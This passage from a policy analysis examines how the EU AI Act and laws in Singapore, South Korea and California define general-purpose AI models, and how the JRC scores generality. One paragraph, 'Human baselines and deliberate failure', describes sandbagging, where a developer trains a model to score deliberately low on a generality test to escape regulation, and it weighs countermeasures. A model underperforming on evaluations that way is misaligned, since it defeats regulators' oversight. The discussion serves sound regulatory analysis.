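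The Commission's chess example supports the second argument. Chess players write their moves as text, such as Nf3 for a knight moving to f3, and a chess program can easily do the same. The Commission says only that a chess model fails the criterion "if" it can't generate text or the other listed outputs, which doesn't settle whether written moves are enough. But the example would make little sense if they were. Nearly any model could then meet the output condition, since a weather model can print "19 degrees". A developer whose model writes molecules as strings could also avoid the condition by switching to diagrams.

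Both arguments lead to the same result for this model, because designing molecules is a narrow set of tasks and paragraph 20 would exclude it anyway. Neither step depends on whether the molecules are medicines or poisons. If the developer also trained the model to answer chemistry questions in English, the model would clearly generate language, and its provider would find it harder to show that its abilities were narrow.

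The robot model takes in camera images and spoken instructions and outputs arm movements, which are not on the Commission's list. It fails the criterion even if it can cook, fold laundry, change a tyre and bandage a wound. A model with the same skills that also described its plan in a sentence before each job would meet the criterion, although the description adds very little to what the robot can do.

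### How a model without the listed outputs could qualify

Under paragraph 20, a model that does not meet the criterion is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This wording comes from Article 3(63), and the paragraph does not add how many tasks are needed or how to count them. The guidelines give no example of a model that qualifies this way, and their only example of a model within the rules is a text model that meets the criterion.

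Judging by its exclusions, the European Commission doesn't seem to consider a model general just because it covers many subjects within one kind of activity. It treats "modelling weather patterns or physical systems" as a narrow set of tasks, although physical systems include the airflow over a wing, the heat in a furnace and the sway of a bridge. It also treats playing chess or video games as narrow, although video games can involve driving, trading and planning cities.

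The Commission's treatment of physical simulators is hard to reconcile with its treatment of image models. It accepts that a model that can draw anything suits a wide range of distinct tasks, but its examples suggest that a model that could simulate any physical system would have only one task. Simulating a furnace and simulating a bridge are arguably less alike than drawing them. Paragraph 19 emphasizes flexible content, which a simulator does not produce, but Article 3(63) refers only to tasks.

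Three types of model might test the paragraph:

- The silent robot model is the best candidate. Cooking and bandaging are distinct tasks on any ordinary view, and other companies could build the model into warehouse machines, kitchens and care homes, which would satisfy the Act's requirement that a model can go into a variety of downstream systems.
- A model that operates a computer through mouse movements and key presses could fill in a tax return or edit a film. It probably doesn't need paragraph 20, because key presses spell words and the model can therefore write.
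- An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Developers use such models in search engines, spam filters and plagiarism checkers. The model suits many products but does the same thing in each, so it probably fails the requirement for a range of tasks.

If a developer advertised its robot model as able to do any household job, the Commission would have an obvious reason to examine it. Otherwise, somebody would have to test the model on many tasks, and paragraph 20 does not specify who. A provider whose model fails the criterion has little reason to volunteer for that testing. The paragraph may matter more for small chatbots than for robots, because it also covers a model that generates good text but took only 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

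### Singapore and South Korea

Outside the EU, definitions often rely more on output type to indicate generality. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals, up to 30 July 2026, from jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. These contain 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or of a type of it. Only eight define general-purpose AI itself, while 27 define generative AI. More than two-thirds of the 52 do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, and instead convey breadth by listing kinds of content. Schwab and colleagues find this understandable, since drafters can more easily describe such models by what they produce.

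Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, published in 2024, defines its scope by type of output alone. Schwab and colleagues point out that it therefore includes a small generative tool and leaves out a general model that generates no content. It would cover a logo generator trained on a single graphics card but not the robot model, which generates no content. Singapore does not define scope this way in everything it has published, since their table includes at least one Singaporean definition that mentions a variety of tasks. The framework is voluntary, so it places little burden on a small developer covered by mistake.

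South Korea's binding AI Framework Act of 2025 and its implementing decree set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a model must also meet a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. The Korean threshold and the EU's 10^25 threshold both pick out the most advanced models, but meeting the EU's is enough by itself to create a presumption of systemic risk. A chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the Korean class.

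Here are five invented models under the three approaches:

| Invented model | Training compute | Meets the EU's indicative criterion? | Within Singapore's 2024 framework? | Meets South Korea's compute condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chatbot | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medium chatbot | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logo generator that works from text | 10^20 FLOP | No: too little compute | Yes | No |
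| Silent robot model | 10^24 FLOP | No: output | No | No |
| Weather model | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No: output | No | Yes |

Output type is not one of the three Korean conditions, and Schwab and colleagues report no Korean definition that mentions a variety of tasks. If their summary is complete, whether South Korea's rules cover the weather model depends on the other two conditions. The model might well be state of the art, at least among weather models, but it would probably fail the severity condition because its forecasts are unlikely to cause serious harm. A dangerous narrow model could meet all three conditions if it was large enough.

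## Measuring the range of tasks a model can do

Both the EU and the state laws require that a model be able to do a "wide range" of tasks. Training data, size and output type are only indirect evidence of that range. To check it directly, a regulator would have to decide what counts as one task and how many tasks make a wide range, because the laws don't specify either.

### What counts as one task

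The number of tasks a model can do depends on how finely someone describes them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that translates posts on a social network. They add that if the model counts as very general because its use is "social media", basic software such as encryption should count as even more general, presumably because far more products rely on it.

Weighting uses by their financial value produces odd results too. According to a leaked document, OpenAI and Microsoft privately regarded an AI system as general if it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. El-Mhamdi and colleagues respond that, by a similar measure, BlackRock's investment software Aladdin, which managed $21.6 trillion in assets in 2020, would probably be much more general than any language model.

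Another option is to count how many tasks on an official list a system can do. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) discuss a proposal to call a system general-purpose if it could foreseeably carry out about ten tasks on an EU list. No such list existed, so they suggested some existing lists as alternatives. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has 19,500 task statements, grouped into about 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, has 213 tasks, such as identifying the legal moves in a chess position.

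A cut-off of ten would be easier to reach on some lists than on others. O*NET's task statements count "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. On a list this detailed, even the hypothetical weather model might reach ten, because forecasts for an airport, a farm and a power station could each fall under a different occupation. The model would probably match only one or two of the 300 broader activities, and none of the BIG-bench tasks. A large chatbot would reach ten on any of the lists.

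Uuk and colleagues also warn that a numerical threshold gives developers an incentive to stay below it, and that a list needs constant updating as new products create new tasks. But leaving the question open has drawbacks too. In a survey they cite, 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under an early draft of the Act, and another 13% weren't sure.

Tasks are hardest to count when a model does several things within one field. ESM3, a model that fills in missing information about proteins, can generate new protein sequences, predict a protein's shape, find a sequence that folds into a given shape, label a protein's function and refine a design step by step. A biologist might count these as five tasks and a lawyer as one. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the AI Act does not specify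 whether generality within a single field is enough to make a model general-purpose.

Counting tasks also doesn't show how well a system does them. Uuk and colleagues point out that a crude autocomplete program could in theory write a complex report, but would do it badly. They therefore consider measuring how well a system performs its tasks, how easily people can adapt it to new ones, and whether it develops abilities that nobody trained it for. Adaptability, which California's definition also uses, clearly distinguishes some general models from narrow ones. The makers of the game AI Dungeon customised the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found prompts that gave them access to the rest of its abilities. Nobody could do the same with a face recognition system. Unplanned abilities are harder to use as a test, because a developer can't always predict them and may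 not have found them all.

### The Joint Research Centre's method

Burden and colleagues avoid a long list of tasks by testing a few abilities that many tasks require. They note that the meanings of "task" and "wide range" depend on each other. A regulator could count a few broad domains or many specific problem types and get the same result, as long as it adjusted the required number to match.

They wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published it in October 2025, three months after the Commission's guidelines. The Joint Research Centre says that its experts' work informed the guidelines, but these rely on the indicative criterion of compute and output type instead of this method. The method has five steps:

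1. Decide exactly what to test: the model, the modalities it uses, and any tools it may call on, such as web search or a calculator.
2. Exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions may be written, spoken or given through a few examples.
3. Test the remaining models in four cognitive domains, and set each domain score at the level of difficulty where the model succeeds half the time.
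4. Combine the four scores into one, for example by averaging them.
5. Compare the result with a cut-off.

The four domains are attention and search (finding relevant information in a stream), comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction (generalising from examples or instructions), and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues chose them from a list of 14 abilities that also includes navigation, planning and physical movement. They accept that other choices would be defensible.

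The test questions come from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They collected 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks and had a language model follow written rules to rate how much of each ability every question demands. Ratings start at 0, for no demand, and have no upper limit, although the rules describe levels only up to 5. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from "all A are B, some B are C" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of the ratings against human judgements.

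To score a model's reasoning, an evaluator takes all the questions that rate 3 for reasoning and discards any that rate above 3 for any other ability. Otherwise the model might fail a question because it doesn't know an obscure fact and appear to reason badly. The evaluator records the proportion of correct answers and repeats this at the other levels. If a model answered 90% correctly at level 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, its reasoning score would be 4.

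This is more informative than an average benchmark score. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that averaged 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. It is hard to predict from that average whether the model will solve a particular question, even one known to be very easy.

### Results for 15 language models

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models from 2023 to 2025. The table shows the results for nine of them at three possible cut-offs. The "distilled" models are small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

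| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | General at 3.5? | General at 4.0? | General at 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 3.63 | 3.58 | Yes | No | No |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | 3.64 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | 3.70 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | Yes | No | No |
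| Distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.34 | Yes | Yes | No |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored slightly higher than a Llama model almost 13 times its size. Zhou and colleagues' findings help to explain this. They found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while models that reason step by step before answering do much better at reasoning, learning and abstraction. Two of the four domains favor models trained to do this. None of the four measures knowledge, although Zhou and colleagues' questions also have ratings for five areas of knowledge.

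Leaving knowledge out of a test of generality is questionable, because a small model that reasons well but knows little medicine, law or history can do fewer jobs than one would expect from its score. Adding knowledge would probably lower the small distilled models' scores relative to those of the large Llama models.

### Why the cut-off matters more than the averaging method

Burden and colleagues compared three kinds of average. The arithmetic mean lets a strong score make up for a weak one, the geometric mean allows this less, and the harmonic mean allows it least. Based on their published scores, all three averages classify the 15 tested models identically at every cut-off from 1.00 to 5.00 in steps of 0.25. The number of models classified as general does depend on the cut-off, falling from eight at 3.5 to four at 4.0 and one at 4.5.

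The averages agree because each model scored about equally well in all four domains, which a specialised model might not do. Suppose a mathematics model scored 4 for attention, 2 for comprehension and expression, 4 for learning and 6 for reasoning. Its arithmetic mean would be 4.0, its geometric mean 3.7 and its harmonic mean 3.4. With a cut-off of 4.0, it would count as general by the arithmetic mean and narrow by the other two. It would also count as general if a regulator required a pass in three of the four domains, which Burden and colleagues suggest as one possible rule. They consider the arithmetic mean a reasonable choice because it is simple and gives almost the same results as the other averages, but their tests don't show whether the results would also be close for specialised models.

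Similar scores across the domains also make it doubtful that the method measures breadth. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores are about as even as o1's, but lower. A cut-off of 4.0 would therefore classify GPT-3.5 Turbo as not general-purpose because it does everything less well, not because it does fewer things. GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, whose many uses prompted EU legislators to rethink the Act. Article 3(63) does require competence, but a cut-off that excludes this model is hard to reconcile with the history of the definition.

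Burden and colleagues name GPT-4o as a model that people intuitively call general-purpose and that a cut-off of 4.0 captures. However, its published mean is 3.90, and its geometric and harmonic means are lower still. Their chart of possible outcomes uses steps of 0.25, and by these scores GPT-4o passes at 3.75 but fails at 4.0. If GPT-4o is the standard for what people call general-purpose, the cut-off has to be below 4.0. A cut-off of 3.75 would still exclude the Llama model with 405 billion parameters, which falls short by 0.02.

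Burden and colleagues leave the choice of cut-off to the competent authority and advise recalibrating it periodically as models improve. Schwab and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks a model performs, regardless of how it compares with its contemporaries. By that definition, an unchanged model is as general in 2028 as it was in 2025, but it could fall outside the law if regulators simply raised the cut-off along with the best models.

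Some researchers prefer degrees of generality to a single threshold between narrow and general systems. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels for AI agents, up to a system that can do every human cognitive task. They criticise an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues that recognised only narrow and general systems. Levels would suit a law that increased its duties gradually, but the laws discussed here need a yes or no answer, so a regulator would still have to choose one level as the threshold.

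### Beyond language models

All 15 models in the study are language models, and all the questions are text. Zhou and colleagues left hearing out of their list of abilities because it does not apply to language models. In 2026, the ADeLe Team, which developed the questions and ratings, still described an extension to multimodal models and robots as future work.

Step 2 excludes any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, so it clearly excludes the weather model. ESM3 is harder to classify. Its users prompt it with part of a protein or with keywords for a function, which is a kind of instruction, but all its possible answers are about proteins. Step 2 would exclude ESM3 if "flexible" means flexible across fields, but might not if it means flexible within one field.

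The robot model that follows spoken instructions but produces only movements would pass step 2 and have trouble with step 3. Burden and colleagues say that tests should match a model's modality and that success in one modality is enough. They also left physical movement out of the four domains, because many demanding cognitive tasks don't need it. An evaluator could test the robot's reasoning by having it sort blocks according to a logical rule, but would have to design and rate hundreds of such tests. The robot might therefore get a low score, or no score, even if it could do many different jobs.

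Image and video models are more promising. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, report that the video model Veo 3 could do many things it was not explicitly trained for, such as outlining objects, editing images, and solving mazes and symmetry puzzles. Evaluators could use puzzles like these to test reasoning in video models, because the answers are visual. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes Veo 3, and describe its visual reasoning as an early form. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), a benchmark paper, notes that researchers had rarely explored reasoning in video models until then.

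Even for language models, researchers disagree about which abilities to measure. ADeLe Team cites statistical analyses of models' results that found one, two or three underlying abilities. It attributes the disagreement to the changing set of models and to narrow selections of benchmarks, and argues for defining the abilities in advance, as it does. The OECD and Google DeepMind have each proposed different lists. Experts assign the levels for the OECD's list instead of calculating them from test results. ADeLe Team thinks the initial choice of list matters little if researchers then check how well it predicts performance. But the choice could still matter a lot to a company whose model is just above the cut-off on one list and just below it on another.

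### Human baselines and deliberate failure

A score of 4.0 does not correspond to a fixed level of human ability. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the scale so that one person in 10 can solve a problem at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and so on, but they have not yet applied this to the published scores. If the existing levels turned out to match, a model scoring 4.0 would be able to solve half the problems that only one person in 10,000 can solve. Requiring that score would then be a very strict reading of "competently".

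Calibrating the top of the scale would be expensive, because the researchers would need about 100,000 participants to expect one correct answer to a level 5 problem. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on problems of medium difficulty and extrapolating, or recruiting experts for the hardest ones. The choice of participants also affects the result, since a chemistry problem would look easier if tested on science graduates than on the general public.

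Developers could also make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but a company whose model scored 4.13 could escape a cut-off of 4.0 by lowering the score by less than 0.15. It could train the model to answer questions like those in the test poorly, while leaving its abilities intact for customers. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled testing conditions with restricted access to the questions. They also recommend publishing the data sets and code so that others can reproduce the results, but publication makes the questions easier to recognise. A regulator could keep a separate set of questions unpublished, but providers could not use those to check their own models before release.

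### Whether a general model is a good target for regulation

Wang and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even if a test could measure generality perfectly. They think general models are a poor target for regulation.

Specialised systems for hiring, lending and choosing tenants all help someone make a decision about a person, so they share risks such as unfair treatment, and one set of rules can cover them. A general model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The risks include discrimination, unsuitable content, invented legal sources and security flaws, which have little in common. A rule for the model itself has to ignore the details that create each risk. According to Wang and colleagues, it then has to rely mostly on technical properties such as size and compute, which are easy to measure but often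 poor proxies for harm. They recommend regulating how people use AI and what results from it.

They also doubt that anyone can evaluate a general model reliably in isolation. An evaluator can check a loan-scoring system against actual repayments, but a general model has no single task to check. Tests of broad abilities such as reasoning are often only weakly related to performance in real work, and fine-tuning or different prompts can change how the same model behaves.

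There is some evidence against this last point. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of Zhou and colleagues' research, reports that ability scores predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed at new tasks. That is a much closer connection than Wang and colleagues describe, but the tasks came from benchmarks, so the result may not hold for office work with a model that a company has fine-tuned and connected to its own data.

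Wang and colleagues themselves give the best reply to the main objection. They accept rules based on a model's technical features as a last resort, if three conditions hold. Rules about uses must be impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the technical rules must outweigh their harms. Their example is catastrophic harm, such as the use of general models to make biological weapons, because regulators may not be able to act in time once the harm has begun.

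This reply is persuasive for the kinds of harm on California's list. A bank can follow a rule about lending decisions, and a regulator can fine it if it doesn't. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon will ignore a rule about how to use chatbots, so the developer is the final party in the chain that is likely to comply. General models have so many uses that they are difficult to regulate and no one can list every dangerous use in advance, which is a reason to place some duties on the developer.

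The reply applies better to the state laws than to the EU's. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly concern catastrophic risk, but the EU's basic duties apply to every general-purpose model, including those that pose no severe risk, so they need a separate justification. A reasonable one is that companies that build products on a model cannot see how its provider trained it, so only the provider can supply the documentation they need to follow the rules for their own uses.

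None of the three conditions refers to the number of tasks a model can do. They would justify regulating any model that could cause severe harm and that regulators could not control through rules about its use. A legislature that relied on this argument would need to know how dangerous a model is, and a score for attention, comprehension, learning and reasoning is only indirect evidence of that.

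## Weather, materials and robotics models that are called foundation models

Researchers now use the term "foundation model" for systems that forecast the weather, simulate atoms or move robot arms. Many of these systems do several jobs within one field, which makes them harder to classify than a number-plate reader or a chatbot. The label has no legal effect, because California's SB 53 and the matching state laws apply their own three conditions. A model that a company calls a foundation model in a scientific paper may therefore not be one under California law.

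### The research definition

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, and can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. Its examples include BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP (a model that matches pictures with captions). The report acknowledges that the underlying methods were decades old and that the change was in their scale and scope. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did passably on many tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do.

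The definition does not specify how much the downstream tasks must differ from one another. To a meteorologist, storms, smog and ocean waves are a wide range. Scientists also liked that one expensive round of pretraining can support many cheap adaptations. In robotics, "foundation model" often means little more than a model that is pretrained and then adapted. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes robot foundation models simply as systems that use large-scale pretraining before developers adapt them to specific tasks.

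The Stanford report also warns that defects in a foundation model carry over to every model adapted from it. This applies within a single field too. If a weather model represented the tropics badly, the error could spread to the pollution, wave and storm forecasts built on it. This risk is a good reason to document such a model carefully, but it is a different concern from the mass-casualty incidents in SB 53.

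### Aurora, a weather model with four uses

Microsoft's Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) pretrained it to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, so the training targets came from the data itself. They used more than a million hours of data, or about 114 years. This is longer than the satellite weather record because the data include past forecasts and climate simulations.

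They then adapted the model to four uses:

| Use | What changed after pretraining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 5 days ahead | Fine-tuning on gases and fine particles | Matched or beat the European Copernicus service's forecasts on 74% of targets, about 50,000 times faster |
| Ocean waves, 10 days ahead | Fine-tuning on wave height, period and direction | Matched or beat the standard numerical model on 86% of targets |
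| Tropical cyclone tracks, 5 days ahead | Fine-tuning on weather data, plus a simple rule that finds the lowest air pressure | Beat the official forecasts of seven centres on every target |
| Detailed weather, 10 days ahead | Fine-tuning on a finer grid | Beat numerical models on 92% of targets |

Aurora is a foundation model under the research definition. For every air pollution target, fine-tuning the pretrained model gave better results than training from scratch, by 54% on average. The four uses are weaker evidence that Aurora can do distinct tasks. Cyclone tracking is hardly a separate ability, since a few lines of software can find the storm's position in an ordinary weather forecast. Pollution and waves are better evidence because the model had to learn to predict new quantities, but the result is still a forecast.

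Pretraining took about two and a half weeks on 32 of Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10^14 low-precision operations a second. If the chips ran at half that speed, as the European Commission assumes in its own estimates, the compute was:

32 × 1.56 × 10^14 × 1.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Fine-tuning would add to this, though Bodnar and colleagues describe it as needing much less compute. The hypothetical weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would use more than 25,000 times as much compute as Aurora's pretraining.

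### UMA, a universal model of atoms

Chemists often need to know the energy of a group of atoms because it determines whether a crystal is stable or how tightly a drug binds to a protein. The standard method, density functional theory, calculates the energy from quantum mechanics. It is slow because doubling the number of atoms multiplies the computation by about eight. A trained model can approximate the energy in less than a second, and doubling the number of atoms only doubles the computation.

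Such models usually cover one branch of chemistry. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained at Meta on five: materials, molecules, catalysts, molecular crystals and porous solids that can capture carbon dioxide. The training data were about 500 million atomic structures labelled with energies and forces from density functional theory, so the training was not self-supervised. The medium-sized model has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure. Wood and colleagues estimated the pretraining budget at around 10^22 FLOP.

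Without fine-tuning, the same model performed about as well as specialised models or better across a range of tests. But for one set of materials benchmarks, the team fine-tuned it to match the settings used to produce the reference data.

Small models with a conventional design did worse when trained on all five branches of chemistry than on one, while large models generally did better. Within chemistry, size therefore seems to help a model become more general, as recital 98 of the EU AI Act assumes.

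Wood and colleagues call the medium UMA model the most "general-purpose" of its family, and *UniFFBench* (2025), a benchmark paper, calls the family "universal foundation models". Neither phrase has its legal meaning here. In this field, "universal" has often meant that a model handles nearly all chemical elements, and Wood and colleagues warn that some models with that label may fail on molecules. UMA directly outputs an energy, from which software derives forces and stresses.

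### Robot models that start from a language model

Robots need to recognise the objects they handle. Recordings of robots are scarce but captioned pictures are plentiful, so many developers start with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, and train it further to produce movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026) review 89 works in *Vision-Language-Action Models* and report that most recent models of this type have 3 to 7 billion parameters. A newer group has fewer than a billion parameters and runs on consumer graphics cards.

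Physical Intelligence, an American company, published a robotics model called π0.5 in April 2025 and released its roughly 3 billion parameters that September. The π0 family combines an existing vision-language model, PaliGemma, with a smaller network that generates short sequences of movements. The original π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of people operating robots by remote control. For π0.5, the company also used web images with questions and captions. Before generating movements, π0.5 predicts the next subtask in words.

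Other teams have widely adapted π0.5. The top two entries in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics competition with household tasks, used it, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a 2026 entry built on the same architecture. Physical Intelligence has developed newer models, including π0.7, but π0.5 has a published compute estimate of 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP, from Epoch AI. This includes the compute used to train PaliGemma, because Epoch AI counts the full training history of any parameters that affect the robot's actions.

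Google announced a more ambitious system, Gemini Robotics 2, on 30 July 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), the main model can walk a humanoid robot across a room, tie knots and adapt to a new robot body within hours. A separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles conversation with people and plans long jobs. Google's 2025 version brought the reasoning abilities of Gemini 2.0, a general model, to robots. Epoch AI left that version out of its data because it could not reliably estimate the compute.

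### A robot model that starts from video

Some robotics developers do not start from a language model. Rivière and Denain name 1X, which derives a robot's actions from a video generator; SkildAI, which pretrains its systems in simulation across many robot bodies; and Generalist AI, which uses large collections of real robot recordings. None of the three appears in Epoch AI's compute data.

A better case for comparison is one of Nvidia's Cosmos models, which has 7 billion parameters and predicts how a video will continue. Meta researchers fine-tuned it for robot control on DROID, a collection of robot recordings. A model like this can help control a robot arm by predicting what the camera would see after a possible movement, given its current view. Planning software runs the model on many possible movements and chooses the one whose predicted view is closest to the goal.

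Epoch AI estimates that this version of Cosmos was trained with 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its estimate for Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, another robot model of the same date, is 2.3 × 10^22, about a sixtieth as much. Cosmos generates video, and the Commission's list of outputs includes video generated from text. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts a numerical summary of the next view instead of a picture, so it has no video output that a regulator could cite.

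### The four models under the legal definitions

The table applies every condition to Aurora, UMA's medium model, π0.5 and the robot version of Cosmos. "The order" is Executive Order 14110.

| Condition | Aurora | UMA, medium | π0.5 | Cosmos, robot version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 3(63): significant generality | Unclear: recital 98 suggests yes, the Commission's weather example no | Probably not | Unclear: depends on which of PaliGemma's abilities remain | Unclear: depends on how much of the video generator's range remains |
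| EU Article 3(63): competent at a wide range of distinct tasks | Probably not: all are forecasts | Probably not: all are calculations about atoms | Unclear: many chores, uneven reliability | Unclear |
| EU Article 3(63): fits a variety of downstream systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| EU recital 98: a billion parameters, much data, self-supervision at scale | Yes | No: labelled data | Probably, through PaliGemma | Probably |
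| Commission's criterion: above 10^23 FLOP | No | No | No | Yes |
| Commission's criterion: language, text-to-image or text-to-video | No | No | Yes: it writes subtasks | Unclear: only if it still accepts text |
| The order and SB 53: broad data | Only if one field can be broad | Only if one field can be broad | Yes, through PaliGemma | Probably |
| The order: generally uses self-supervision | Yes | No | Unclear: depends on how one classifies the robot data | Yes |
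| The order: at least tens of billions of parameters | No | No | No | No |
| The order: applicable across a wide range of contexts | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| The order: high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| SB 53: designed for generality of output | Probably not | No | Unclear | Unclear |
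| SB 53: adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | Unclear: four uses, all environmental | Unclear: five branches of chemistry | Probably | Unclear |
| SB 53: above 10^26 operations | No | No | No | No |

All four models were too small to meet the order's definition, and all are far below California's compute threshold for frontier models. Most of the difficult classifications are in the EU rows.

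Aurora fits the description in recital 98 almost word for word, but it closely resembles the weather model that the European Commission places outside its rules. The Commission still says its approach "builds on" the recital.

A court would probably reach the same result as the Commission, though it might not rely on the guidelines to do so. The definition in Article 3(63) depends on what the model can competently do. The recital is not binding and is best read as a rule of thumb for language models, one that evidence about a particular model can override. Microsoft could show that Aurora only makes environmental forecasts. It could also argue that six-hour prediction is not self-supervision in the recital's sense, because forecasting is the job people use the model for. This argument is weaker, since nothing in the recital concerns the purpose of the training.

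There is some basis for saying that Aurora performs several "distinct tasks". Pollution forecasting involves chemistry that wave forecasting does not, and different agencies traditionally run separate software for each. Aurora would qualify if the term meant tasks that previously needed separate systems, but that reading would also make many ordinary scientific programs general, and nothing in the Act suggests that legislators were worried about those.

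Recital 98 covers Aurora but not UMA because of an incidental difference in how they were trained. UMA's medium model has slightly more parameters than Aurora and at least as strong a claim to breadth in its field, but it was trained on answers that chemists had calculated in advance. The recital would cover a similar model pretrained by hiding atoms and having the model fill them in.

### Why a robot's language model matters

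A robotics model might still be able to give legal advice because much of it was originally a language model, whereas the weather model Aurora cannot, whatever the input. How much of the language model's ability remains depends on which of several methods developers use to train it for robotics.

PaLM-SayCan, a Google robot system from 2022, uses a frozen language model, meaning its developers did not change the model's parameters. The model helps choose among the robot's skills and keeps all its other abilities. Legally, it is a general model inside a robot system, much like the language model behind an airline's booking assistant.

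Google trained RT-2, which expresses robot movements as text, on both web data and robot recordings. Physical Intelligence also included web data in π0.5's training. Kadam and Parsa report that in tests the web data mainly helped π0.5 with objects absent from the robot recordings, and that it had no statistically significant effect on overall success. A company that wanted its robot model to count as narrow could perhaps drop the web data without losing much performance.

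Training on movements can also damage what the language model learned earlier. According to Kadam and Parsa, the risk arises when developers attach an untrained movement network, because its early corrections flow back into the language model's parameters. A technique called "knowledge insulation" blocks those corrections. Engineers have a practical reason to use it, because damage to the language model can also slow robot training, but it also preserves the abilities that may make the model count as general under the law. Two robot models with the same purpose, size and compute could get different legal classifications because only one developer used insulation.

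A regulator could fairly easily test whether a model kept its general language abilities by giving it the same written questions before and after the robot training. If the scores fell sharply, the provider would have a good case for treating the model as narrow. If they barely changed, the model would still have those general abilities, and selling it as a robot controller would not take it outside Article 3(63).

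Physical tasks done by robots might count as a wide range of tasks even if the model has no chatbot abilities. The provider could still argue that the model does not perform them "competently". Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations involved robots fine-tuned for particular tasks in particular settings. Laundry folding and tidying were exceptions, because Physical Intelligence's models could do them in unfamiliar homes. The company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on one set of difficult household tasks, which included using a key. Kadam and Parsa also cite evidence that some models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

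Robotics models fit California's definition, which lacks the word "competently", more easily than the Commission's criterion. SB 53 defines an AI model partly by its ability to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Movements are therefore outputs, and a model built to make any movement a job requires could be "designed for generality of output" even if it produced no words. Google announced Gemini Robotics 2 as "One brain. For any robot.", which would support that reading.

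Google divides the work between two models, which makes them harder to classify. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a model for understanding video and directing robots' tasks. This model communicates with people, so it clearly generates language. The model that moves the robot could become narrower if the planning model took over most of the reasoning. A law that assesses each model separately might then cover the planning model but not the one that moves the robot.

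### How close these models come to the thresholds

The table below compares the largest relevant models with the compute thresholds. It also includes AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, because it shows how early a narrow system passed 10^23. Epoch AI estimated all the figures except those for Aurora and UMA.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the Commission's 10^23? | Extra compute needed to reach 10^25 | Extra compute needed to reach 10^26 |
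|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | About 7.5 × 10^21 | No | 1,300 times | 13,000 times |
| UMA | About 10^22 | No | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| π0.5 | 6.1 × 10^22 | No | 160 times | 1,600 times |
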